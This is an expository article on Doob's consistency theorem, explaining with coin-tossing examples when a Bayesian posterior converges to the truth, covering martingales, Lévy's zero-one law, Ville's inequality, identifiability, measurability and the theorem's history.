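# Doob's consistency theorem: when a Bayesian posterior converges to the truth

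## What the theorem says and the ideas it uses

Doob's consistency theorem is a result in probability theory about how a Bayesian's opinions change as evidence accumulates without end. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses and revises them by conditioning on each new observation. Joseph L. Doob, an American mathematician, argued in a short 1949 paper that these probabilities eventually concentrate on the true hypothesis, with probability one, provided that an unlimited record of the data would identify it. Statisticians use the theorem as an easy way to show that a method of inference will eventually find the truth. Philosophers argue over whether it makes Bayesians too confident in themselves. The theorem has conditions that are easy to overlook, most of which can be introduced with a single coin.

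### A coin with two possible biases

A statistician has a coin whose probability of landing heads is either 0.5 or 0.7. She has no reason to favour either value, so before tossing the coin she gives each value probability 1/2. These probabilities are her *prior*. She then tosses the coin 100 times and gets 70 heads.

A coin with heads probability 0.7 produces any particular sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails with probability $0.7^{70}\times 0.3^{30}$, while a fair coin produces it with probability $0.5^{100}$. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 3,700 to 1 in favour of the biased coin. Her prior odds were even, so her odds on 0.7 are now about 3,700 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.9997. This is her *posterior*, the probability of a hypothesis conditional on the data seen so far.

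More tosses push the same way. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 1.4 and each tail multiplies them by 0.6, so after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads the posterior probability of 0.7 is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.4^{-h}\times 0.6^{-(n-h)}}.$$

If the coin has heads probability 0.7, the fraction of heads converges to 0.7 by the strong law of large numbers. The natural logarithm of the odds then grows by about 0.082 per toss on average, so her posterior probability that the coin has heads probability 0.7 tends to 1. If the coin is fair, the logarithm falls by about 0.087 per toss on average and that posterior probability tends to 0. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the same argument for a symmetric pair of hypotheses, where a signal has probability $q$ under one and $1-q$ under the other.

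This calculation works because the odds are easy to write down when there are only two hypotheses and the tosses are independent. Doob's approach avoids the calculation but requires some vocabulary.

### The vocabulary

The *joint distribution*, written $P$, is the probability measure over the parameter and data together. One samples from it by drawing the parameter from the prior and then drawing the data from the model with that parameter. In the coin example, this means picking 0.5 or 0.7 with equal chances and tossing the resulting coin forever. Under $P$, the first toss lands heads with probability 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7. This is the probability the statistician should assign to heads before seeing any data.

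The *information after $n$ observations*, $F_n$, is the collection of events whose truth or falsity the first $n$ observations determine. For example, $F_{100}$ contains "at least 60 heads in the first 100 tosses" but not "toss 101 lands heads" or "the heads probability is 0.7".

The *limiting information*, $F_\infty$, is the smallest sigma-algebra (a collection of events closed under complements and countable unions) that contains every $F_n$. It consists of the events whose occurrence the whole infinite record determines. For example, "the long-run fraction of heads is 0.7" is in $F_\infty$ but in no $F_n$. By the law of large numbers, this event coincides, up to probability zero, with "the heads probability is 0.7". An event is *settled in the limit* if it coincides in this sense with an event in $F_\infty$.

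The *indicator* of an event $A$, written $1_A$, is the random variable that is 1 when $A$ is true and 0 when $A$ is false. If $A$ is "the heads probability is 0.7", the statistician's posterior probability of $A$ is the expected value of $1_A$ given the tosses so far, written $E[1_A \mid F_n]$. This turns a statement about probabilities into one about averages, so the proof can use theorems about averages.

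*Almost surely* means except on a set of outcomes of probability zero. A coin with heads probability 0.7 could in principle land heads half the time in the long run, but the sequences in which it does so have total probability zero. Whether an event happens almost surely depends on the probability distribution. The event "the long-run fraction of heads is 0.5" has probability 0 under the biased coin, 1 under the fair coin, and 1/2 under the joint distribution.

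A *martingale* is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything seen so far, equals the present value. The statistician's posterior is a martingale. It starts at 0.5. A head on the first toss, which she expects with probability 0.6, raises it to 0.583, and a tail lowers it to 0.375. The average is $0.6\times 0.583 + 0.4\times 0.375 = 0.5$, so she knows the toss will change her posterior but expects no change on average. This calculation uses the joint distribution. Someone who knew that the coin was biased would put the chance of a head at 0.7 and expect her posterior to rise to about 0.521.

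### The theorem in words

Doob's theorem concerns a parameter drawn from the prior and an endless series of independent observations drawn from the distribution that goes with it. If the parameter is *identifiable*, meaning that different values give different distributions of the data, then almost surely under the joint distribution of the parameter and the data, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the true value tends to 1. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) also shows that the posterior mean of any function of the parameter tends to its value at the true parameter, as long as the function has a finite mean under the prior.

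Behind this stands a more general fact, which assumes neither independent observations nor a parameter of any particular kind. If a hypothesis $A$ is settled in the limit, then

$$P(A \mid F_n) \to 1_A \quad \text{almost surely under } P.$$

Probabilists call this result Paul Lévy's zero–one law because the limit can only be 0 or 1. *Mostly contracting random maps* (2024) gives a compact modern statement in an appendix, along with the version for quantities other than indicators. Doob's theorem follows from combining this law with a proof that independent observations from an identifiable model determine the parameter in the limit.

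### Converging, and converging to the truth

People often confuse the claim that the posterior probability of a hypothesis converges with the claim that it converges to the truth. The first claim holds for every hypothesis $A$ in the model and for any data, relevant or not, because the posterior probability is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 and therefore converges almost surely (the next section has the proof). The limit is $P(A \mid F_\infty)$, the probability that the agent would give to $A$ after seeing the entire record. This limit equals the truth value of $A$ only if the data settle $A$ in the limit.

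A small change to the coin example shows that a posterior can converge without converging to the truth. Suppose that biased coins come from either a northern or a southern workshop, and that coins from both land heads with probability 0.7. The statistician gives probability 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/4 to each workshop. If the coin is fair, her posterior for "northern" goes to 0, as it should. If the coin is biased, "northern" and "southern" keep equal posteriors, since no toss favours one over the other. Their sum tends to 1, so each tends to 1/2, although the truth value of "northern" is either 0 or 1. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior for "northern" is already just below 0.5, and a billion more tosses of the biased coin will leave it there. To learn which workshop made the coin, she would need other evidence, such as a maker's mark.

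Recent proofs follow the same division. The main consistency proof in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) first uses martingale theory to show that the posterior means converge, then uses a separate "recovery condition" to show that the limit is the right one. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) considers coins whose heads probability may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The martingale property alone shows only that the posterior mean has a limit, and Doob's theorem is needed to show that this limit equals the true heads probability. The second step takes much more work than the first. Miller calls the convergence step a direct application of a standard theorem and spends most of the proof on recovering the parameter from the infinite data.

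Neither claim says how fast the posterior converges. For the two coins, we can calculate the speed from the odds, but that calculation relies on the model, not the theorem. The theorem would still hold if the posterior needed a trillion tosses to move.

### Whose probability is one

The "probability one" in the theorem is calculated from the agent's own joint distribution, which she built from her prior and her model. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) describes Lévy's result as a cornerstone of Bayesian epistemology and takes the underlying measure to represent an agent's degrees of belief. With probability one by that measure, her estimates of a quantity converge to its true value. In *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures*, Cosma Shalizi (2008) writes that Doob's result makes Bayesians "subjectively certain they will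 converge on the truth", which does not show that they will converge under the distribution that produces the data. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) calls the result "interesting but prior-dependent".

How much this matters depends on the prior. With the two coins it does not matter at all. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the posterior fails to converge to the truth when the coin has heads probability 0.7. The joint distribution gives that coin weight 1/2, so the joint probability of failure is at least $\varepsilon/2$. By the theorem, the joint probability is zero, so $\varepsilon = 0$. The same argument applies to the fair coin. An outsider who knows which coin it is can therefore be as sure as the statistician that the posterior will converge to the truth.

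If the heads probability can be anything between 0 and 1, with a smooth prior over the whole range, each single value has prior probability zero. The argument then no longer works, because failure at one value adds nothing to the joint probability of failure. The posterior is *consistent* at a parameter value if, when the data come from that value, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of it tends to 1 almost surely. Doob's theorem gives consistency at every value outside some *exceptional set* whose total prior probability is zero, but it does not identify the members of that set. For coins, one can check directly that a smooth prior that is positive over the whole range gives consistency at every value, but this does not follow from the theorem.

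### Where the theorem came from

The convergence half is older than Doob's paper. Bru and Eid (2009), in *Jessen's Theorem and Lévy's Lemma*, trace its earliest general forms to two 1934 results, one by Lévy and one by the Danish analyst Børge Jessen. Jessen reached his through the theory of integration in infinitely many variables, with no apparent interest in probability. Lévy's version concerned the probability of an event, which is the case that matters for posteriors. Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2009), in *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability*, cite Section 41 of Lévy's 1937 book for the standard statement and prove a version that does not assume a probability measure on the outcomes.

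Jean Ville introduced the word "martingale" in a 1939 thesis on the foundations of probability, and Doob then built the general theory. In 1940, Doob published the theorem that martingales converge almost surely. According to Locker (2009), in *Doob at Lyon*, this theorem was entirely Doob's own, and Ville had not noticed it.

Doob presented the application to statistics at a colloquium in Lyon in 1948, and the paper is usually cited as 1949, when the proceedings came out. Part of the five-page paper is a martingale proof of the strong law of large numbers. The rest is about "inverse probabilities", the old name for reasoning from data back to a parameter. Doob assumed a prior density and a model in which different parameters give different distributions. In the long run, the observed frequencies determine the distribution, which determines the parameter, so the parameter is a function of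 the infinite sequence of observations. For martingale theory to apply, this function has to be measurable, which roughly means that one can assign probabilities to statements about its value. Doob noted that this followed from the other assumptions and found it "somewhat surprising". It then follows from the martingale theorems that the posterior mean tends to the parameter and the posterior variance tends to zero.

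Lévy attended the colloquium but asked Doob nothing about the lecture, which did not cite Lévy. Lévy later said that he learned only in 1950 that martingales were the processes he had been studying since 1935. Locker reports that only the statistician C. R. Rao asked Doob questions, and that Rao wanted to know whether the method could work without a prior.

Doob's argument was right in outline, but Miller describes the original justification as "hardly even a sketch". The gap was in the measurability that had surprised Doob. Aad van der Vaart's 1998 textbook proved that the posterior concentrates for parameters in Euclidean space. Ghosh and Ramamoorthi followed in 2003, and Ghosal and van der Vaart treated the general case in 2017, but both left many details to the reader. Miller's paper fills in those details, almost seventy years after Doob presented the theorem in Lyon.

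### What a user has to check

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular posterior will converge to the truth has four questions to answer.

- Is the matter settled in the limit? The bias of the coin is, and the workshop it came from is not.
- Does the way of collecting data allow that? A gambler who stops tossing after an early run of tails has a finite record forever, and no finite record separates 0.5 from 0.7 with certainty.
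- Which truths does the prior neglect? Liang gives the extreme case, a prior with all its weight on one number. The theorem then holds trivially, and the agent never learns any other value.
- Is the truth in the model? If the coin's heads probability is really 0.6, the statistician with her two hypotheses will in the long run become certain that the coin is fair.

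## The first check: do the data settle the question in the limit?

The tosses settle the coin's bias in the limit, but not which workshop made the coin. For any event $A$, let $M_n = P(A \mid F_n)$. We still need to prove that, under the joint distribution $P$, $M_n$ converges almost surely to $P(A \mid F_\infty)$, and that this limit equals $1_A$ almost surely if and only if $A$ is settled in the limit.

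The "if" part is Lévy's zero–one law. The "only if" part means that if the full record doesn't settle a question, more data of the same kind won't settle it either.

### The posterior as a running estimate

The coin example showed that one particular posterior was a martingale. The general reason is short. Averaging over the possible values of the next observation undoes the conditioning on it, so

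$$E[M_{n+1} \mid F_n] = E\big[E[1_A \mid F_{n+1}] \,\big|\, F_n\big] = E[1_A \mid F_n] = M_n.$$

The middle step is the tower property of conditional expectation. Conditioning first on the finer information and then on the coarser information gives the same result as conditioning on the coarser information alone.

The tower property also applies with $F_\infty$ in place of $F_{n+1}$, so $M_n = E[Z \mid F_n]$, where $Z = P(A \mid F_\infty)$. Each posterior is therefore her current estimate of the same number $Z$, and proving convergence means proving that these estimates approach $Z$.

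### Ville's inequality

The proof needs a bound on how high a martingale can climb. Let $N_0, N_1, N_2, \dots$ be a martingale that is never negative and starts from a known value $N_0$. For any $c > N_0$,

$$P(N_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{N_0}{c}.$$

Ville published this inequality in 1939. To see why it holds, let $N_n$ be the fortune of a gambler who plays a fair game and cannot go into debt. She stops when her fortune reaches $c$, or at round $m$ if it has not reached $c` by then. Because the game is fair, her expected fortune when she stops is $N_0$. Her final fortune is at least $c$ if she reached $c$ and at least 0 if she did not, so its expected value is at least $c$ times the probability that she reaches $c$ by round $m$. That probability is therefore at most $N_0/c$ for every $m$, and letting $m$ grow gives the inequality. The argument also works for a *supermartingale*,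 a sequence whose expected next value is at most the present value, because her expected fortune when she stops is then at most $N_0$.

### Why the posterior converges

Suppose first that $A$ is settled in the limit. The proof replaces $A$ with an event that finitely many observations can decide. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a stage $k$ and an event $B$ in $F_k$ such that exactly one of $A$ and $B$ happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

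With the two coins, let $A$ be the event that the heads probability is 0.7, and let $B$ be the event that the first 100 tosses give at least 61 heads. The probability that exactly one of these events occurs is about 0.02. If $B$ is instead the event that the first 400 tosses give at least 242 heads, that probability is about 0.00002.

Such a $B$ exists for every settled event, not just in the coin example. The collection of events that finite-stage events can approximate to any accuracy contains every $F_n$. It also contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any countable list of them, because finitely many events on the list account for nearly all the probability of the union. So the collection is a sigma-algebra and contains all of $F_\infty$. The step for unions uses countable additivity, and the proof fails without it.

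Now let $D$ be the event that $A$ and $B$ disagree. From stage $k$ onwards the agent knows whether $B$ happened, so her posterior for $A$ can differ from $1_B$ only to the extent that she thinks $A$ and $B$ might disagree:

$$|M_n - 1_B| \le P(D \mid F_n) \quad \text{for } n \ge k.$$

The right-hand side is itself a non-negative martingale, and it starts at $P(D) \le \varepsilon$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches a given level $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\delta$. If it never does, and if $A$ and $B$ agree, then $M_n$ stays within $\delta$ of $1_A$ from stage $k$ onwards. Therefore

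$$P\big(|M_n - 1_A| \ge \delta \text{ for some } n \ge k\big) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \varepsilon.$$

Such a stage $k$ exists for every $\varepsilon$, though a smaller $\varepsilon$ may require a later one. So the probability that $|M_n - 1_A| \ge \delta$ for infinitely many $n$ is zero. This holds for $\delta = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on, so $M_n$ converges to $1_A$ almost surely.

For the two coins, with $k = 400$, $\varepsilon = 0.00002$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.002. So before the first toss, the statistician can be 99.8% sure that her posterior will be within 0.01 of the truth at toss 400 and every later toss. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) favours a similar reading of convergence, as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations.

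If $A$ is not settled, the same argument works with $Z$ in place of $1_A$. The event $B$ is replaced by a quantity $Y$ that the first $k$ observations determine and whose expected distance from $Z$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that the agent's expectation of $|Z - Y|$ ever gets large, and it follows that $M_n \to Z$ almost surely. *Martingale Convergence Avoiding the Upcrossing Inequality* (Hofbauer-Tsiflakos, 2010) gives this general version in full. Its approximation errors shrink like $2^{-k}$, so the probabilities of large deviations have a finite sum and, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many such deviations occur. According to Hofbauer-Tsiflakos, the modern proof hardly differs from the "extremely simple" one that Lévy proposed to Jessen.

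The general result agrees with the special case because $Z = 1_A$ when the data settle $A$. The conditional expectation of a quantity given $F_\infty$ is defined as the quantity that $F_\infty$ determines and that has the same average as the original over every event in $F_\infty$. If $F_\infty$ determines $1_A$, then $1_A$ itself meets this definition.

### Why an unsettled question stays open

For the converse, it helps to measure how much uncertainty remains. An event with probability $M_n$ has variance $M_n(1 - M_n)$, which is largest at $M_n = 1/2$ and zero when $M_n$ is 0 or 1. The expected value of this posterior variance is also the expected squared distance between the posterior and the truth:

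$$E[(1_A - M_n)^2] = E[M_n(1 - M_n)].$$

This number can only fall as data come in. The mean of $M_n$ never changes, and the changes in a martingale are uncorrelated with its past, so

$$E[M_n(1 - M_n)] - E[M_{n+1}(1 - M_{n+1})] = E[(M_{n+1} - M_n)^2].$$

Each observation therefore lowers the expected variance by the expected squared change it causes in the posterior. With the two coins, the first toss lowers the expected variance from 0.25 to about 0.24.

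Let $M_\infty = P(A \mid F_\infty)$ be the limit of the posteriors. Since the posteriors are bounded and converge, the expected variance falls to $E[M_\infty(1 - M_\infty)]$, which is zero exactly when $M_\infty$ is almost surely 0 or 1. In that case, let $B$ be the event $M_\infty = 1$, which belongs to $F_\infty$. The probability that $B$ happens without $A$ is the average of $1 - M_\infty$ over $B$, which is zero. The probability that $A$ happens without $B$ is the average of $M_\infty$ outside $B$, which is also zero because $M_\infty$ is almost surely 0 there. Hence $A$ coincides with $B$ up to probability zero, so $A$ is settled in the limit.

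It follows that, under the joint distribution, the posterior converges to certainty in a falsehood with probability zero. If it does not converge to the truth, it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. For the event "the coin came from the northern workshop", the prior variance is $1/4 \times 3/4 = 3/16$. The posterior converges to 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the expected variance converges to $1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$. Even infinitely many tosses therefore remove only a third of the prior variance on average.

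A statistician who cannot work out the limit by hand can estimate the expected variance by simulation. She draws a parameter from her prior, draws data from the model, computes the posterior and records $M_n(1 - M_n)$, then averages over many repetitions. If the average levels off above zero as $n$ grows, the data probably do not settle the question. A finite simulation cannot distinguish a positive limit from a very slow decline to zero, so she still needs an argument about the model to be sure.

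### A hidden bit and a single reading

The simplest failure involves a bit that is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. A sensor reads the bit once and reports the correct value with probability 0.9. Every later observation is a coin toss independent of the bit. Let $A$ be the event that the bit is 1.

If the sensor reports 1, the posterior probability of $A$ rises to 0.9, and if it reports 0, the probability falls to 0.1. The coin tosses do not change this probability, so $M_1 = M_2 = \dots = M_\infty$. The expected variance drops from 0.25 to 0.09 at the first observation and stays there. No event in $F_\infty$ approximates $A$ better than "the sensor reported 1", which disagrees with $A$ with probability 0.1, so the approximation step of the proof cannot get $\varepsilon$ below 0.1.

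The agent has made no mistake. Her posterior is *calibrated*, meaning that the bit is 1 in 90% of the runs where she gives 1 a probability of 0.9. But in one run out of ten the sensor misreads the bit, and she then gives the true value a probability of 0.1 forever. If she starts without knowing the bias of the irrelevant coin, she will learn it to any accuracy but learn nothing more about the bit.

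More readings would help if their errors were independent. Two readings agree with probability 0.82, and the value they agree on then has posterior probability 81/82, or about 0.988. Otherwise they cancel and the posterior returns to 0.5. The expected variance after two readings is about 0.055, and it falls to zero as the number of independent readings grows without limit, since the more frequent report is eventually the correct one. If a fixed fault in the sensor makes every reading repeat the first, additional readings provide no further information.

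### How far the posterior can mislead on the way

Even when a question is settled in the limit, an early run of unlucky data can push the posterior in the wrong direction. Ville's inequality limits how likely this is. Suppose that $A$ is true and has prior probability 1/2, and consider the odds against $A$,

$$O_n = \frac{1 - M_n}{M_n} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{not } A)}{P(\text{data} \mid A)},$$

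which start at 1.

Given $A$, these odds form a non-negative supermartingale. The next observation $x$ multiplies them by the ratio of its probability under "not $A$" to its probability under $A$, both conditional on the data so far. Averaging this ratio given $A$ means weighting it by the probability of $x$ under $A$, which cancels the denominator and leaves the total probability, under "not $A$", of the observations that are possible under $A$. This total is at most 1, and it equals 1 unless some observations are possible under "not $A$" but impossible under $A$. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same cancellation to prove that the posterior odds against a true null hypothesis are a martingale.

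The posterior of $A$ is at or below 0.01 exactly when the odds against $A$ are at least 99. By Ville's inequality,

$$P(M_n \le 0.01 \text{ for some } n \mid A) \le \frac{1}{99}.$$

The bound covers the whole infinite sequence at once. Someone who wants to discredit $A$ and stops collecting data at the most damaging moment still has at most a 1 in 99 chance of bringing the posterior of a true $A$ down to 0.01. For a general prior probability $p$ and a level $m$ below $p$, the bound is

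$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

A hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1 therefore has a weaker guarantee. If it is true, the chance that its posterior ever falls to 0.01 is at most 1/11.

No number smaller than 1/99 would be correct for every model. For example, a test might always come out positive when $A$ is false, and with probability 1/99 when $A$ is true. A positive result makes the odds against $A$ exactly 99, so when $A$ is true, the odds against it reach 99 with probability exactly 1/99.

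Usually the true chance is somewhat lower, and de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show where the difference goes. For a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 and has probability $p_b$ of ever reaching a level $b > 1$,

$$1 = b\,p_b + V_b + D_b + R_b.$$

$V_b$ is the expected overshoot, which is how far the process jumps past $b$ when it crosses. $D_b$ is the total expected decrease before crossing, which is zero for a martingale. $R_b$ is the expected final value of the process on paths that never cross. If the process is a likelihood ratio, $R_b$ is also the probability of never crossing when the rival hypothesis is true.

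Suppose that, of the two coins, the biased one is being tossed. Both coins can produce heads and tails, so the odds against 0.7 are a martingale and $D_b = 0$. A fair coin would eventually drive those odds past 99, so $R_b = 0$ and only the overshoot remains. The odds rise only on a tail, which multiplies them by $1/0.6$, so when they first reach 99 they are still below 165. The chance that the posterior of the true hypothesis ever falls to 0.01 is therefore between 1/165 and 1/99. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice and notes that it holds with equality for certain processes with continuous paths, which cannot overshoot.

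The sensor is at the other extreme. After the reading, the odds against $A$ are either 9 or 1/9, so they never reach 99, which gives $p_b = 0$ and $R_b = 1$. The posterior of $A$ therefore cannot fall to 0.01, whether $A$ is true or false.

When $A$ covers many parameter values, the bound applies only to the average probability over those values, weighted by the prior, and the posterior may behave much worse at some of them. If a single value carries a fraction $w$ of the prior weight of $A$, the bound at that value is $1/(99w)$. For $w = 0.01$ this is greater than 1, so it doesn't restrict the probability.

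Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, explain that each new observation, on average, raises the posterior of the true parameter value or leaves it unchanged. With only two candidate values, the posterior of the false one therefore falls or stays the same on average, but with three or more, the posterior of a false value can rise on average.

Suppose a coin's heads probability is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.7, with equal prior probabilities, and the true value is 0.6. On average, one toss raises the posterior of 0.6 from 0.333 to 0.357 and the posterior of 0.7 from 0.333 to 0.375. The toss is mainly evidence against 0.1, and 0.7 gains more from this than 0.6 does. Hart and Rinott show that the expected posterior of a false value can go down and up many times, even for independent coin tosses. This is consistent with Lévy's law, which concerns only the posterior's limit.

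### No rate of convergence

The figure of 400 tosses came from binomial probabilities for two particular coins. In general, the proof guarantees only that some finite stage $k$ exists for each $\varepsilon$, and $k$ can be arbitrarily large.

*Fluctuation bounds for ergodic averages of amenable groups* (2019) notes that martingale convergence has no uniform rate and describes an easy way to slow down any example, which is to replace $F_n$, the information available at time $n$, with $F_{\lfloor \log n \rfloor}$. A statistician then sees a new toss only when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of about 2.7, so she waits about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ time steps to see 100 tosses. Her posterior still converges to the truth almost surely. For models that a computer can handle, *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* identifies when a computable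 rate exists.

Some weaker quantitative facts do hold for every model. One comes from the usual proof of martingale convergence, which counts *upcrossings*, the occasions on which the process climbs from below one level to above a higher one. Suppose a trader can buy and sell a ticket that pays 1 if $A$ is true, at a price equal to the current posterior probability of $A$. She buys whenever the price is below 0.4 and sells when it next exceeds 0.6. Each completed trade earns at least 0.2, and a ticket she never manages to sell costs her at most 0.4. Since the price is a martingale, her expected profit is zero, so the posterior climbs from below 0.4 to above 0.6 at most twice on average, however long the data continue.

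*On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) turns bounds on crossings and fluctuations into *metastable* rates, which locate long stretches where a process is nearly still. For posteriors, a simple version follows from the variance calculation. If we divide the observations into 2,500 consecutive blocks, with any lengths chosen in advance, even a billion observations each, the expected squared changes across the blocks add up to at most 0.25. At least one block therefore has an expected squared change of at most 0.0001. By a relative of Ville's inequality, the chance that the posterior moves more than 0.1 from its starting value during that block is at most 1%. Which block it is depends on the model, and the posterior may move a long way afterwards, so a long quiet stretch doesn't show that it has reached its limit.

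## Independent, identically distributed data: recovering the parameter

Lévy's law implies that a posterior converges to the truth whenever the infinite sequence of observations determines what the truth is. For independent draws from one unknown distribution, we still need to show that the sequence determines the value of an identifiable parameter.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

Draw a parameter value $\theta$ from a prior $\Pi$ on a set $\Theta$, then draw observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ independently from the distribution $P_\theta$. Miller makes three assumptions about this model:

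- The parameter set and the set of possible observations are Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces.
- For every event $A$ about a single observation, $P_\theta(A)$ is a measurable function of $\theta$.
- If $\theta \neq \theta'$, then $P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$.

The theorem has a part about estimators and a part about posteriors. For estimators, let $g$ be any real function of the parameter with a finite mean under the prior. Then

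$$E[g(\theta) \mid X_1, \dots, X_n] \to g(\theta) \quad \text{almost surely under the joint distribution.}$$

For posteriors, there is a set $\Theta_1$ of parameter values, with $\Pi(\Theta_1) = 1$, at which the posterior is consistent.

A posterior can concentrate near the true value without its mean converging. For example, if it puts probability $1/n$ at a distance of $n^2$ from the truth and the rest near the truth, its mean diverges. The estimator part of Doob's theorem rules this out for almost every parameter value when the prior mean is finite. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) applies this part to a function and to its square, so the posterior variance of the function tends to zero.

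The first assumption keeps the spaces from being too large or too irregular. A metric space is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the rational numbers do on the real line. It is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Borel sets are those built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. The second assumption makes the joint distribution possible, because the probability of a data event is an average of $P_\theta$-probabilities over the prior, and only a measurable function has such an average. The third assumption is identifiability.

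Almost every model in applied statistics meets these conditions. The theorem requires no densities, no smoothness in $\theta$ and no bound on the parameter set. Kleijn (2022), in *The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics*, identifies separability as the condition most likely to fail when the parameter is a function. The space of integrable functions on the real line is separable, but the space of bounded functions is not. Among common classes of smooth functions, Sobolev spaces are separable but Hölder spaces are not.

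Whether a model satisfies the assumptions can also depend on how we measure distance between distributions. Suppose every observation equals an unknown number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so that a single observation reveals $\theta$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Any two different values of $\theta$ give distributions at total variation distance 1, so no countable set of distributions comes close to all of them. If we use the distance $|\theta - \theta'|$ instead, the model satisfies every assumption.

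### From the record to the parameter

If the observations are real-valued, the strong law of large numbers implies that, for each rational number $q$, the fraction of observations at or below $q$ almost surely converges to the probability under $P_\theta$ that an observation is at most $q$. There are countably many rational numbers, and a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero, so almost surely all these fractions converge at once. Their limits give the distribution function at every rational number, which determines the whole distribution. For general observations, Miller replaces the events "the observation is at most $q$" with a countable family of sets that is closed under finite intersections and generates all the measurable sets.

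The family of events has to be countable because, when the observations have a continuous distribution, no record has frequencies that converge to the true probability for every event. For example, the set of observed values has probability zero, but its observed frequency is one because every observation falls in it.

Let $E$ be the set of pairs $(x, \theta)$ of an infinite record and a parameter value for which every fraction computed from $x$ converges to the corresponding probability under $P_\theta$. By the argument above, $E$ has joint probability 1. By identifiability, two different parameter values give different probabilities to some set in the family. A fraction cannot converge to both, so each record $x$ appears in at most one pair in $E$. So there is a function $f$ that recovers the parameter from the record, with $f(x) = \theta$ for every pair $(x, \theta)$ in $E$. On all other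 records, $f$ can take any fixed value.

The function $f$ is measurable by the Lusin–Souslin theorem. According to the theorem, if a measurable map between spaces of this kind is one-to-one on a measurable set, then the image of that set and the inverse map are both measurable. The map here sends each pair to its record, dropping the parameter. It is one-to-one on $E$, so its inverse, which restores the parameter, is measurable.

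Since $g(\theta) = g(f(X_1, X_2, \dots))$ almost surely, the full sequence of observations determines $g(\theta)$. Martingale convergence then gives the estimator part of the theorem.

To prove the claim about the posterior, we pass from the joint distribution to individual parameter values. Let $c(\theta)$ be the probability, when the data come from $P_\theta$, that the posterior mean of $g$ converges to $g(\theta)$. By Fubini's theorem, the average of $c(\theta)$ over the prior is the joint probability of convergence, which is 1. Since $c(\theta)$ is never more than 1, it equals 1 for all $\theta$ outside a set of prior probability zero.

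If $g$ is the indicator of a set $B$, this gives an exceptional set that depends on $B$. A parameter value has uncountably many neighbourhoods, and uncountably many sets of probability zero could together cover the whole parameter space. Separability solves this problem by reducing the argument to countably many sets. On the real line, every neighbourhood of $\theta$ contains an interval around $\theta$ with rational endpoints. There are only countably many such intervals, so the union of their exceptional sets has prior probability zero. Outside this union, the posterior probability of each such interval around the true value tends to 1. Every neighbourhood of the true value contains one of these intervals, so its posterior probability also tends to 1.

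The proof uses independence and identical distribution only once, in the law of large numbers. The rest of the proof works for any data from which a measurable function recovers the parameter. Accordingly, *Extending Doob's consistency theorem to nonparametric densities* (Lijoi, Prünster and Walker, 2004) describes Doob's result as the posterior accumulating around the parameter if a consistent estimator of it exists.

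### Why measurability is the hard step

The proof also requires the function $f$ obtained from identifiability to be measurable. The limit of the posterior is a conditional probability given $F_\infty$, which contains only measurable events. If $f$ were not measurable, the infinite sequence of observations could determine the parameter without the posterior concentrating on its true value.

This happens in an artificial example. The axiom of choice gives a set $V$ of numbers between 0 and 1 such that neither $V$ nor its complement contains a Borel set of positive length. Let the parameter be a pair $(u, b)$, where $b = 1$ if $u$ is in $V$ and $b = 0$ otherwise, and let every observation equal $u$. The first observation determines $u$ and therefore $b$. Yet there is a prior on these pairs under which $u$ is uniform and $b$ is independent of $u$, with probability 1/2 for each value. Under this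 prior, the posterior probability that $b = 1$ is 1/2 after every observation.

This model has a measurable family of distributions and an identifiable parameter, but its posterior is inconsistent at every parameter value. It violates only the assumption that the parameter set is Borel, because the set of pairs $(u, b)$ is not a Borel subset of the plane.

Even with Borel sets, the proof has to project a set of pairs onto the records, and the projection of a Borel set may not be Borel. Mikhail Souslin discovered this about ten years after Henri Lebesgue asserted, in 1905, that the projection of a Borel set in the plane onto a line is always Borel. The projection in Doob's theorem does give a Borel set because it is one-to-one on $E$, and Miller needs the Lusin–Souslin theorem to prove this.

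There is often an easier way to show that the recovery function is measurable. If an explicit estimator converges to the parameter, as the sample mean does for the mean of a normal distribution, then the recovery function is a limit of measurable functions and is therefore measurable. The Lusin–Souslin theorem covers models for which no such estimator is known.

### A coin with any bias

A coin lands heads with unknown probability $p$, which has a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the posterior density is proportional to $p^h(1-p)^{n-h}$, which is the Beta$(h+1, n-h+1)$ distribution. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, this is Beta(601, 401), with mean 0.600 and standard deviation about 0.015.

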